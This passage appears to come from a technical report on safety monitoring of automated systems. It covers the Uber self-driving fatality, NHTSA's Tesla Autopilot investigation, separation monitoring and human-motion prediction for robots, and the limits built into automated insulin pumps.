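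The car, a Volvo XC90, came with its own automatic emergency braking, which could have served as an independent monitor of Uber's software. Uber switched it off during automated driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. With the factory system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but in a track test in Britain, the same model also avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or greatly reduced the speed of impact.

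The only remaining safeguard was the operator, who had a television programme streaming on her phone and had spent 34 per cent of the driving time looking down. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react and could probably have avoided Herzberg or reduced the impact. It gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

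Nineteen minutes earlier, the system had sounded an alert because it was disengaging, and the same operator had taken control 3 seconds later, close to the average in the 129 studies. In the fatal case, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

A camera recorded the operator's face, so Uber could have known that she was not watching the road, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. About five months before the crash, the company had also removed the second operator from its test cars, which left the remaining operator with more to do and no one in the car to notice phone use. The NTSB found that Uber's poor oversight and its failure to plan for operator complacency contributed to the crash.

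Regulation 171 did not exist then, but its limits suggest what a live monitor could have done. A warning after 5 seconds of looking away would have come at about the time the operator looked up unprompted, too late to stop. But earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds. Under the regulation's schedule, the car would have begun to stop after 18 seconds. In the three minutes before the crash she looked down 23 times, which a rule about repeated glances might have caught.

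When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, monitored their attention in real time and ended the suppression. It also moved its own radars to another frequency so that the Volvo system could stay on. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told investigators the revised software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact.

### The Autopilot investigation

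Uber's operator was a trained employee in a test car, whereas Tesla sold its level 2 system, Autopilot, to the public. Autopilot combines cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, with a steering function called Autosteer.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began investigating Autopilot in August 2021 after Teslas had run into parked emergency vehicles. By June 2022, the investigation covered 830,000 cars and 16 such crashes, with 15 injuries and one death (Fortune, 2022). NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) categorizes a larger set of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially thought to have been in use.

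| Type of crash | Number | Fatal |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost its grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver turned off Autosteer, apparently by accident | 111 | 0 |
| The car was using a test version of Full Self-Driving, a more advanced Tesla system | 75 | 1 |
| Other, unclear, unrelated to Autopilot or another vehicle's fault | 414 | 15 |

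For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA could estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. The hazard would have been visible for at least 5 seconds in 59 of these crashes, and for at least 10 seconds in 19 of those 59. The simulated driver in Regulation 157 stops from 130 km/h in 138 metres, and a car holding that speed covers that distance in under 4 seconds, so an attentive driver on a dry road should have avoided most of the 59 crashes. But in 82 per cent of the 135 incidents with suitable data, drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

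NHTSA found that many of these drivers crashed "despite fulfilling Tesla's pre-recall driver engagement monitoring criteria", which is direct evidence against inferring attention from hands on the wheel.

In the accidental overrides, drivers took over the steering without knowing it, a form of mode confusion. If a driver turned the wheel hard enough, Autosteer switched off but the cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed with nobody steering. In the part of the review that examined crashes most closely, 43 of 55 such cars crashed within 5 seconds. Other manufacturers' systems paused automatic steering while the driver made a correction and then resumed it, which NHTSA considered a better way to keep drivers involved.

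The review cannot show whether Autopilot is more or less dangerous than ordinary driving. It contains only crashes, so it leaves out every time a driver intervened successfully. The automatic reports Tesla received also mostly covered crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only about 18 per cent of the crashes that US police record. NHTSA concluded from how the crashes happened and a comparison of designs that Tesla had combined a "weak driver engagement system" with software that drivers could use almost anywhere.

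### The recall and the follow-up inquiry

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States. The company said in its recall report that it did not agree with the regulator's analysis and was acting voluntarily to resolve the investigation, but it accepted that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update that made alerts more prominent and added checks on drivers who used Autosteer away from motorways. Drivers who were repeatedly inattentive could also lose access to Autosteer, according to Teslarati.

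NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and opened another the same day to find out whether the update was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in updated cars. It also notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that in NHTSA's tests with the cabin camera covered, the warnings began no sooner after the update than before.

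Nobody can tell from 20 crashes whether the update made crashes rarer unless they know how far the updated cars had driven on Autopilot. The tests are more informative because they show that a driver who covered the camera would get no earlier warning.

By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars (98.8 per cent) had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This is an excellent completion rate for a recall, but it does not measure whether drivers are attentive.

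### The rules in late 2026

In January 2026 a UNECE working party endorsed changes to Regulation 171 that would let level 2 cars start manoeuvres such as overtaking without asking the driver to confirm. Drivers could take both hands off the wheel on motorways but would need to hold it on other roads, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). The council, which campaigns for road safety, considers the change risky.

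The same package strengthens driver monitoring and requires manufacturers to report on cars in service (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R171*, 2026). Norway's representative welcomed the better monitoring but warned that hands-off driving and automatic manoeuvres could bring assistance too close to automated driving (meeting record, GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The complacency research supports this concern. A car that overtakes by itself gives its driver less to do and more reason to trust it, while the driver's legal duty to supervise stays the same. The working party sent the package to a vote in June 2026. A further proposal, still under review in May, would extend hands-off driving to some roads that resemble motorways.

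In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One of the two texts is a regulation for countries that use UN type approval. It is not yet in force, because governments received it in late July and have six months to object (United Nations, 2026). The other is a global technical regulation, which also matters to countries that do not use UN type approval, such as the United States and China.

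China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for level 2 systems in September 2025, with a planned start in 2027. It would require cars to check whether drivers have their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, awards points for cameras that detect distracted or drowsy drivers. Its ratings have no legal force, but manufacturers often fit equipment that no law yet requires in order to earn five stars.

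### Approval before sale and investigation afterwards

These rules rely on three kinds of assurance evidence:

| Approach | What the manufacturer provides before sale | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|
| Type approval | Design documents and a vehicle for track and road tests | A government authority |
| Safety case | A structured argument, with evidence, that the whole system is acceptably safe | The authority or an assessor |
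| US self-certification | Its own declaration that the vehicle meets federal standards | The manufacturer, though NHTSA can investigate later |

Type approval works well for requirements that an examiner can time or measure. A test can establish that a warning appears within 5 seconds, but it is much harder to test whether a bored owner will respond to it after a year of uneventful commuting. To address this, Regulation 171 combines tests with a design audit and monitoring of cars in use. UNECE concedes that it cannot guarantee that drivers will read or understand the instructions.

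In a safety case, the manufacturer has to state its assumptions about people and support them. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the new global technical regulation requires a safety case, a safety management system and reporting after sale. The weakness is that the manufacturer chooses the argument. If it assumes that 99 per cent of people take over within 10 seconds, the assessor needs enough expertise and data to challenge that number.

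Self-certification allows new technology onto the road quickly, but it depends on standards that may not exist. Uber broke no federal rule when it disabled the Volvo's emergency braking, because no rule required the braking. In 2019 the NTSB criticised NHTSA for having no safety standards for automated driving and for making safety reports voluntary. Only 16 developers had submitted one, although 62 had permits to test in California alone. The decisive evidence about Autopilot came from crashes, and by the time of the recall driver misuse had apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal ones.

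Crash statistics cannot easily replace the other evidence before a car goes on sale. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a manufacturer would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95 per cent confidence that its system does better. For a level 2 car, the measured crash rate would describe the software and an attentive driver together. That rate could change as drivers grow complacent or with every software update, so monitoring after sale has to track what drivers do as well as how often they crash.

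## Robots that slow down or stop when people come near

Someone working beside an industrial robot has no controls to take over and may not be looking at the machine. In speed and separation monitoring, a sensor measures the distance to the person, and the robot slows down or stops before that distance gets too short. The robot's program is the primary controller, and the backup controller stops the arm. The sensor has to be safety-rated, which means its maker has shown that it rarely fails in a dangerous way.

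*A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes a common version that divides the floor into three zones. The robot works at full speed while the person is in the green zone, slows down when they enter the yellow zone, and stops when they enter the red one. Such systems typically do not measure how fast the person is moving, so their designers have to assume a speed.

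Some installations allow gentle contact, but under separation monitoring the robot has to stop before it touches anyone.

### The protective distance, term by term

The smallest distance at which the robot can still stop in time is called the protective separation distance, S_p. If the person and the robot approach each other at constant speeds until the robot brakes, it is

S_p = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

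Here v_h is the person's speed, v_r is the robot's, T_r is the reaction time and T_s is the stopping time. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives v_h as 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk, when the system does not monitor the person's speed.

Suppose the robot is moving towards the person at 1 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes steadily to a stop in 0.3 seconds. The last three values below are invented.

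| Term | What it allows for | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| v_h(T_r + T_s) | The person keeps walking until the robot has stopped | 0.64 m |
| v_r T_r | The robot keeps moving before it starts to brake | 0.10 m |
| S_s | The robot moves while braking | 0.15 m |
| C | Part of the body gets past the sensor's boundary before detection | 0.10 m |
| Z_d | The sensor misjudges the person's position | 0.05 m |
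| Z_r | The robot misjudges its own position | 0.01 m |
| S_p | Total | 1.05 m |

The assumed walk accounts for 61 per cent of the total and 72 per cent of the part that comes from movement. The robot has to leave those 64 centimetres even if the person is standing still or walking away. A less precise sensor would reduce the walk's share of the total. For example, a scanner near the floor detects legs but can miss an arm stretched out above it. If C had to be 0.85 metres to allow for that, the total would be 1.80 metres and the walk would account for 36 per cent.

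Every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 centimetres to the required distance, because both the person and the robot keep moving, so the reaction time has to include delays in the sensor and its software. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* calculates a distance of only 0.236 metres for a robot arm moving at 5 m/s, before adding C and Z_d. But the calculation allows just 4 milliseconds for reaction, which is two cycles of the robot's control loop, and assumes that the arm stops within 5 centimetres. If the arm braked steadily over the assumed 0.1 seconds, it would travel 25 centimetres, and the result would be about 0.44 metres.

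### What the worst case costs in speed

The formula also gives the highest speed at which the robot may approach a person at a given distance, as *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) explains. With the braking rate and allowances from the example, the limits are:

| Distance to the person | Highest robot speed towards them |
|---|---|
| 1.50 m | 1.47 m/s |
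| 1.05 m | 1.00 m/s |
| 0.70 m | 0.57 m/s |
| 0.50 m | 0.29 m/s |
| 0.32 m | 0 |

If a worker spends half the shift 0.7 metres from a robot that would otherwise move at 1 m/s, the robot could cover about a fifth less distance over the shift. The loss would be smaller if the robot often moved away from the worker.

Many factories run their robots at one constant speed that is safe in the most restrictive situation, so the robots are slower than necessary the rest of the time. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* proposes using neural networks to locate people's body parts. This would let the robot speed up when every body part is far enough away.

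Predicting where people will go next could let a robot get even closer before it has to slow down or stop. If the worker in the example were certain to stay still, the robot could move at 1 m/s until it was 0.41 metres away. But a person standing still can start walking at any moment, so the monitor needs a human model that estimates how likely this is.

### People as noisily rational

A widely used model assumes that people usually choose actions that help them reach a goal, but sometimes choose worse ones. It gives every available action u in state x a score, Q(x, u), and calculates the probability of each action as

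P(u | x) = exp(β Q(x, u)) / Σ exp(β Q(x, u′))

The sum in the denominator covers all available actions, so the probabilities add up to 1. If one action scores 1 point lower than another, it is less likely by a factor of e^β. When β is 0, the person chooses at random. As β increases, the person becomes more likely to choose the best action. Researchers call this model noisily rational.

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) applied the model to a small drone flying near a walking person. The score for each action the person could take was the negative of the sum of the step's length and the distance then left to the goal. If the person is far from the goal and can step 1 metre in any of four directions, a step towards the goal shortens the remaining distance by 1 metre, a sideways step barely changes it, and a step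 back adds 1 metre.

| Step | Score compared with the best | β = 0.05 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | 0 | 26.3% | 53.4% | 99.99% |
| Left | −1 | 25.0% | 19.7% | 0.005% |
| Right | −1 | 25.0% | 19.7% | 0.005% |
| Back | −2 | 23.8% | 7.2% | Almost 0 |

A robot that uses β = 10 can pass close beside the person because it assigns almost no probability to a sideways step. This becomes unsafe if the person steps around a coffee spill that is missing from the robot's model.

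### Widening the prediction when behaviour stops fitting

Fisac and colleagues interpret β as a measure of how well the model currently explains the person, and not as a measure of how rational the person is. Someone avoiding a spill is behaving sensibly, but the model does not include the spill. After every movement, the robot updates its belief about β with Bayes' rule:

new belief in β ∝ P(u | x; β) × old belief in β

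Suppose the robot initially gives equal probability to β = 0.05 and β = 10. After the person takes three steps towards the goal, it gives β = 10 a probability of 98 per cent. If the person then steps left, that probability falls to 1 per cent, because the step had almost no chance under the confident model, β = 10. The predicted probability that the next step will be to the left rises from about 0.4 per cent to 25 per cent. A planner that rejects points with a collision probability above 1 per cent, as theirs did, would therefore stop planning to fly through that spot.

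The full method uses about ten values of β. It gradually gives old observations less weight, so the robot's confidence in its predictions can recover once the person becomes predictable again.

Fisac and colleagues tested the adaptive method by recording 48 walks by 16 people and replaying them beside a simulated drone. They compared it with two methods that used fixed values of 0.05 and 10. When people walked straight to a goal that the drone had been given, all three methods performed similarly. When people avoided a spill, the adaptive drone generally kept farther from them and reached its own goal sooner. When people walked to a goal that the drone had not been given, the three methods kept similar distances, but the adaptive drone was several seconds faster.

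The drone with β fixed at 0.05 also flew closer to people in the spill test, possibly because an uncertain prediction spreads its probability over many places. If a person is equally likely to be in any of 200 places, each has a probability of only 0.5 per cent, so a planner with a 1 per cent limit can route the drone through any one of them. A worst-case monitor would keep the drone out of all 200.

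The 1 per cent limit also applies to the riskiest moment of a flight, not the whole flight. Five independent moments with a 1 per cent risk each give a combined risk of almost 5 per cent. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation is optimistic, and they rely on the drone to replan as the person gets closer.

Later versions track several people. *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance* (2018) keeps a separate β for each person, so one unpredictable person does not make the robots more cautious around everyone. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) report in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* that earlier real-time demonstrations were limited to slow robots and at most two people. They made the calculation about 300 times faster by simulating many possible walks in parallel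 on a graphics processor. Their system makes 125 predictions per second, so a person walking at 1.6 m/s moves about 1.3 centimetres between predictions. They also showed a real robot moving among several people. However, one of their planners adds a large penalty only when the probability of a collision reaches 10 per cent, which is far too high for a final safeguard.

### Conformal bounds on human movement

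Conformal prediction turns a model's past errors into a region that should contain the person's next position with a chosen probability. It requires recordings that engineers did not use to train the model. For each recording, they divide the model's error by its predicted uncertainty, then sort the resulting scores.

With 999 recordings and a target of 99 per cent, the method uses the 990th smallest score. If that score is 3 and the model now predicts an uncertainty of 4 centimetres for someone's wrist, the region is a sphere with a radius of 12 centimetres around the predicted position. The model can be a neural network that nobody fully understands, because the method uses only its outputs.

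*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime monitor for a robot arm. Cameras and neural networks predict the positions of 13 joints in a nearby person's body, and a conformal bound surrounds each prediction. Before each short movement, the monitor adds an emergency stop to the plan and uses these bounds to check whether the arm could touch any part of the person before it stops. If it could, the arm instead follows the last plan that passed the check, which also ends in a stop.

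They compared this with a worst-case model that starts from the same camera estimate and assumes every body part can move at up to 2 m/s in any direction. The failure rates below are upper bounds at 99.999 per cent confidence.

| Human model | Median volume of the predicted region | Predictions that missed at least one joint | Dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case speed | 0.686 m³ | 0.29% | At most 1 in 6.2 million hours |
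| Conformal, a bound for each joint and moment | 0.090 m³ | 1.3% | At most 1 in 1.05 million hours |
| Conformal, one bound for the whole movement | 0.413 m³ | 0.05% | At most 1 in 52 million hours |
| Learned uncertainty without conformal calibration | 0.011 m³ | 18% | At most 1 in 62 hours |

The uncalibrated network was far too confident, which is good evidence that the conformal step is necessary. Using a separate bound for each joint reduced the median volume by a factor of 7.6. The version with one bound for the whole movement had a lower failure bound and a smaller median volume than the worst-case model, but its largest regions were bigger, so it might stop the robot more often in some cases.

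These rates depend heavily on a simulation. Thumm and colleagues took the failed predictions and placed the person at random within 10 metres of the robot, about 265 billion times. Four placements led to a dangerous failure with the separate bounds. The simulated person was in the robot's path for only 2.3 minutes per hour, but someone who shares a workbench with a robot might be there for 23 minutes. If the risk grew in proportion, the bound would be about one failure in 105,000 hours, and the system would miss its target of one in a million hours.

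The recordings also came from few people. Thumm and colleagues trained the motion model on five people, calibrated it on half of the recordings of a sixth and tested it on a seventh. They aimed for each joint to fall outside its region once in 10,000 predictions, but measured 1.6. The difference could be due to chance, or the seventh person may have moved differently from the sixth.

The researchers did not measure how much faster the robot worked with the smaller regions. In their test of the full system, the software accepted a new motion prediction only about 75 per cent of the time, partly because it rejects unfamiliar images and poses. It can briefly reuse an earlier prediction, which reduces stops, but the conformal guarantee does not cover reused predictions. In every test on a real robot, the arm stopped before the person could reach it, but the researchers do not say how many tests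 they ran.

### When people adapt to the robot

The conformal guarantee requires new movements to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that their order makes no statistical difference. The robot's presence alone can break this condition. Workers may keep clear of it at first, then begin to reach past it once they learn that it always stops.

For example, suppose a region misses 0.1 per cent of movements when engineers calibrate it. A few months later, 5 per cent of movements are quick reaches that workers have learned to make, and the region misses a tenth of those. The overall miss rate is then about 0.6 per cent, six times the promised rate, although the software works as before. Most of the misses happen when a hand is close to the robot.

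*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) criticises an earlier method for calibrating its prediction regions on simulated people with no robot among them. The guarantee therefore fails once the robot's movements change how people walk. The robot could recalibrate while it operates, but it would need a long warm-up period before the guarantee applied. The paper's method simulates how people would respond to a planned path, recalculates the regions and then adjusts the path. This accounts for the robot's effect on people, but the guarantee now depends on simulated people responding as real people would.

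The main experiments by Fisac and colleagues and by Thumm and colleagues used recordings of people, who could not react to the robot, so the experiments cannot measure how people adapt to it. A direct test would be to follow the same workers for weeks beside a working robot and count misses, the times they left the predicted regions. Even with no misses, it would take about 30,000 independent movements to show with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate was below 1 in 10,000.

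The worst-case model is much more reliable, because it stays valid however workers change their habits, as long as they do not exceed the assumed speed. But people can run or lunge faster than that. In the first example, someone who approached at 2.5 m/s from 1.05 metres away would reach the robot while it was still moving at about 0.25 m/s. Thumm and colleagues removed movements faster than 2 m/s from their test data, so their comparison excludes the cases where the worst-case assumption is wrong.

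A factory could use a predictive model to plan the robot's paths away from where people are likely to go, and a worst-case monitor that could override the plan and stop the robot. As in the Simplex architecture, mistakes by the unverified part, here the predictive model, would then only delay the work. The robot would still have to slow down whenever someone came close, so this design would recover only part of the lost productivity.

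### Risk assessment and performance levels

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. Its first part covers the robot, and the second covers the complete installation, including tools, workpieces and surrounding machines. ISO (2025) no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", because whether people can safely work beside a robot depends on more than the robot itself. For example, the same arm is more dangerous carrying a hot metal bolt than a box of tissues.

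The integrator, the company that installs the robot, has to begin with a risk assessment that identifies who could come near the robot, what could hurt them and how the design reduces the danger. The new edition of the standard lists 22 kinds of task to consider, from commissioning to disposal, compared with 10 in the 2011 edition, according to Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. The separation distance has moved from a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, into an annex that installations must follow to comply with the standard.

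Each safety function, such as stopping the robot or monitoring its speed, also needs a performance level from a to e. Level d, a common target for robots that work near people, requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. If 1,000 robots each ran for 4,000 hours a year, a function that barely met this level could fail dangerously about four times a year across the fleet. A failure would injure someone only if a person were in the way.

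The 2011 edition required level d for all robots. The new edition allows level b for the safety functions of small robots, whose moving arm weighs at most 10 kilograms and which exert no more than 50 newtons and move no faster than 250 millimetres per second. For complete installations, the required level now depends on the risk each function has to control, according to *More safety for humans and machines*, from the sensor maker SICK.

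To claim a performance level, engineers have to show not only a low failure rate but also that the system detects its own faults, resists common-cause failures and has sound software. Thumm and colleagues state that their result is "necessary but not sufficient" for level d, partly because their system has a single channel with no backup hardware. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required a design that tolerates single faults. The new edition drops this requirement if the rate of dangerous failures is low enough, according to an interview in *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, from the automation company KEBA. This could make single-channel systems easier to approve, but a regulator should not treat a failure rate from simulated encounters as equivalent to one based on hardware reliability.

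### Measured stopping times

The separation formula is reliable only if the stopping time used in it is accurate. If a heavier load or worn brakes increased the stopping time in the first example from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, the person would walk 32 centimetres further and the robot would travel another 10. The required distance would grow by 42 centimetres, but the allowances could cover only 16. Hartmann and colleagues report that the new edition adds safety functions that limit the robot's stopping time and stopping distance.

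Tests of the complete installation, from sensor to brakes, can catch errors that a calculation misses, but only in the situations that the testers thought of. *Test Robot Arm for Maintaining a Safe Distance to Humans* (2021), a protocol from the EU-funded robot safety project COVR, has testers measure how much distance remains after the robot stops and repeat this for different obstacles, robots and sensors. COVR's *Test 3D Safety Sensors in Speed and Separation Monitoring Cobot Applications* uses a high-speed camera to check whether the system prevents collisions in situations that the testers have identified as hazardous.

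ISO 10218 applies to workplaces where the people near the robot are working adults, and it excludes robots that the public can approach. Lu and colleagues' main example is a shopper in a grocery store. A robot there would need a different standard and a human model that includes children.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, with no period of overlap, according to TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. Harmonised standards will fill in the technical details of the regulation's requirements, according to *The new European Machinery Regulation* from BAuA, Germany's occupational safety institute.

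The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) reports that the regulation's list of high-risk products now includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. The list also covers machines with such a system built in, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*. Manufacturers cannot certify these products themselves and need an independent notified body to assess them, according to Nemko's *EU Machinery Regulation*.

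The phrase clearly covers a monitor that keeps learning from the workers around it. It is less clear whether it covers a network that is frozen after training and then sold, as the motion predictor of Thumm and colleagues could be. Nemko, a certification company, interprets the rule as covering any AI system that performs a safety function. A manufacturer that preferred the narrower reading would still have to show that its predictor was safe, but might avoid the independent assessment.

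A frozen network also cannot adapt when workers change how they move. If the manufacturer retrains it on new recordings, the factory has a different safety component from the one it bought. According to Baker McKenzie, the regulation defines "substantial modification" and requires those who modify machinery to assess the risk. After each retraining, it could therefore be unclear whether the machine needs a new assessment.

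## Automated insulin delivery

Unlike a worker beside an industrial robot, someone who wears an automated insulin pump has several controls, and their own body is the system that the device has to keep within limits. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so people with the disease have to take insulin. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose, which can lead to confusion, unconsciousness and death. Too little can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

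### A loop that runs through the patient

A sensor under the skin estimates the person's glucose every few minutes. An algorithm predicts future glucose levels and calculates an insulin dose, which a pump delivers under the skin. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats the sensor, algorithm and pump as three separate types of device that together make up a dosing system, as MedTech Dive explains.

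The pump delivers a slow background supply of insulin, called basal insulin, and larger single doses, called boluses, for meals or high glucose. ADCES (2026), an American association of diabetes educators, compares five automated systems. All five adjust basal insulin automatically, but users still have to announce meals. In four systems, users enter the grams of carbohydrate, while users of the iLet Bionic Pancreas only choose whether a meal is their usual size, larger or smaller.

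Sha's morphine pump could be safe regardless of why the patient pressed the button, but an insulin pump has to rely on its user to announce meals, because the sensor detects a meal only after glucose has begun to rise. The announcement serves as both a command and a measurement, so a false one can cause errors in the safeguards as well as the dose.

### The layers that limit a dose

The most important safeguard is a limit based on active insulin, the part of earlier doses that has not yet taken effect. No sensor measures this amount, so the software estimates it from the size and time of each dose. The estimate will be wrong if the tube leaked or the person also injected insulin by hand.

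Other limits cap individual doses. Control-IQ, an algorithm from the pump maker Tandem, gives an automatic correction bolus at most once an hour. It delivers 60 per cent of the dose it calculates, up to 6 units, according to the German Diabetes Society's *Tandem t slimX2 with Control IQ* (2022). The Omnipod 5 gives no automatic boluses, but it can raise basal delivery to four times its usual rate.

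All these systems reduce or suspend insulin when they predict low glucose. They also check for signs of sensor error. The MiniMed 780G stops adjusting insulin if its software detects that the sensor may be inaccurate, and prompts the user for a fingerstick reading. The Omnipod 5 sounds an alarm after a long suspension or a long period at maximum delivery.

These checks can't catch every error. The drug hydroxyurea can make a sensor read too high, so both the algorithm and the person checking the display rely on a false reading. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the Omnipod 5 algorithm therefore warns people taking hydroxyurea not to use the algorithm. It gives the same warning to people who can't see or hear well enough to recognise the system's alarms.

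When sensor readings stop, each system needs a fallback. ADCES describes five:

| System | What happens without sensor readings |
|---|---|
| MiniMed 780G | Delivers a fixed rate, then leaves automatic mode if the user enters no fingerstick reading in time |
| Tandem pumps with Control-IQ | Return to the user's preset rates after 20 minutes |
| Omnipod 5 | Delivers a fixed rate set by the algorithm after 20 minutes |
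| twiist | Returns to the user's preset rates within 30 minutes |
| iLet | Continues with fingerstick readings for up to 72 hours, then stops delivering insulin |

The iLet has no preset insulin rates to return to, because users enter only their body weight at the start and the algorithm works out the rest. They therefore need another way to take insulin if the sensor is unavailable for more than three days.

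### How active insulin cuts a dose

Suppose that 1 unit of insulin eventually lowers a person's glucose by 50 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Their glucose is 250, their target is 110, and basal insulin exactly balances the glucose that their liver releases. They have not eaten recently, but 2 units from an earlier bolus are still active. They see the high reading and request 2.8 units, which would be the right dose if no insulin were active:

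(250 − 110) / 50 = 2.8 units

The pump subtracts the 2 active units and permits 0.8. That leaves 2.8 units still to act, which should bring glucose down to 110 mg/dL. If the person received all 2.8 units they requested, 4.8 units would be active and the same arithmetic would give 10 mg/dL, though they would probably lose consciousness long before reaching that level.

An automatic correction based on the same figures would be about 0.5 units instead of 0.8, because Control-IQ delivers only 60 per cent of the calculated dose. Glucose would settle at about 126, a little above the target, but the smaller dose leaves room for error.

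Whether a user can get around the limit depends on the system. ADCES reports that users of the MiniMed 780G cannot change the suggested dose, and that iLet users cannot give themselves a bolus at all. It advises users of the other systems not to override the calculator in most cases. It also warns against "fake carbs", which means announcing food the person does not intend to eat. If the pump gives 1 unit for every 10 grams of carbohydrate, announcing 20 grams of fake carbs adds 2 units, just as an override could.

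### Why the pump cannot brake

Active insulin can put someone outside the safe set while their glucose is still normal. If the lower limit is 70 mg/dL, the person in the example is safe without further action only if

glucose − 50 × active insulin ≥ 70

At a glucose of 120, a person can safely have at most 1 unit of active insulin. With 2 units, the current reading is still fine, but glucose is heading for 20.

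The pump can suspend basal insulin, but it cannot take back insulin that is already under the skin. Suspension helps slowly, because the withheld insulin would also have taken hours to act. Suppose the person normally receives 1 unit of basal insulin an hour, each dose acts evenly over 4 hours, and the 2 active units finish acting 2 hours from now:

| Time from now | Glucose if basal insulin continues | Glucose if the pump suspends it for 2 hours |
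|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 120 |
| 1 hour | 70 | 76 |
| 2 hours | 20 | 45 |
| 6 hours | 20 | 120 |

Glucose is dangerously low after 2 hours, although the suspension has fully made up for the excess insulin after 6 hours. A 30-minute prediction would show a normal 95 mg/dL, so the algorithm needs to look further ahead or account for active insulin. According to ADCES, Control-IQ predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead, the Omnipod 5 predicts it 60 minutes ahead, and the twiist predicts it 6 hours ahead.

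Eating sugar is the quickest remedy, so the patient becomes the backup controller. With the figures above, 5 grams of carbohydrate would keep glucose at about 70 after 2 hours. The traditionally advised 15 grams would leave the person at about 195 after the suspension had taken full effect. ADCES recommends only 5 to 10 grams for mild hypoglycaemia with automated systems, because the algorithm has already reduced insulin.

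Unlike a train, which can stay stopped indefinitely, an insulin pump cannot stay suspended, because glucose would keep rising and ketoacidosis could follow. Returning to a preset delivery rate avoids this, but that rate can be wrong for someone who is ill, exercising or skipping a meal.

Responses to insulin also vary more than brake performance does. If exercise made each unit lower the person's glucose by 70 mg/dL instead of 50, the 2.8 units in the earlier example would take them from 250 to 54 mg/dL. A dose limit low enough to be safe when people are most sensitive to insulin would leave many of them with high glucose on ordinary days.

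### Three hundred virtual patients

Before testing an algorithm on people, engineers can connect it to the UVA/Padova simulator, which researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padua developed. The FDA accepted the simulator in 2008 as a substitute for animal trials of closed-loop insulin control.

In each step, the simulator calculates how food and insulin change a virtual patient's glucose. A sensor model adds measurement error, the algorithm under test sets a dose, and a pump model delivers it. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* describes the virtual population of 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. The simulator's developers drew each patient's characteristics at random from distributions that describe people with type 1 diabetes. Simulating one patient for a day takes less than 2 seconds, according to *Diabetes Technology*, so simulating all 300 takes less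 than 10 minutes.

Testers choose the meals, as *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems* explains, so they can also give the algorithm false information about them. Suppose the person from the earlier examples eats 60 grams of carbohydrate, for which they need 6 units:

| Carbohydrate announced | Meal bolus | Eventual glucose error without further adjustment |
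|---|---|---|
| 60 g | 6 units | None |
| 30 g | 3 units | 150 mg/dL too high |
| None | None | 300 mg/dL too high |
| 90 g | 9 units | 150 mg/dL too low |

The algorithm can add insulin later in the second and third cases, but in the last it can only withhold basal insulin and warn the person. A late announcement can have the same effect as an exaggerated one, because the algorithm may already have given insulin for the rising glucose. ADCES advises iLet users not to announce a meal more than 30 minutes after eating.

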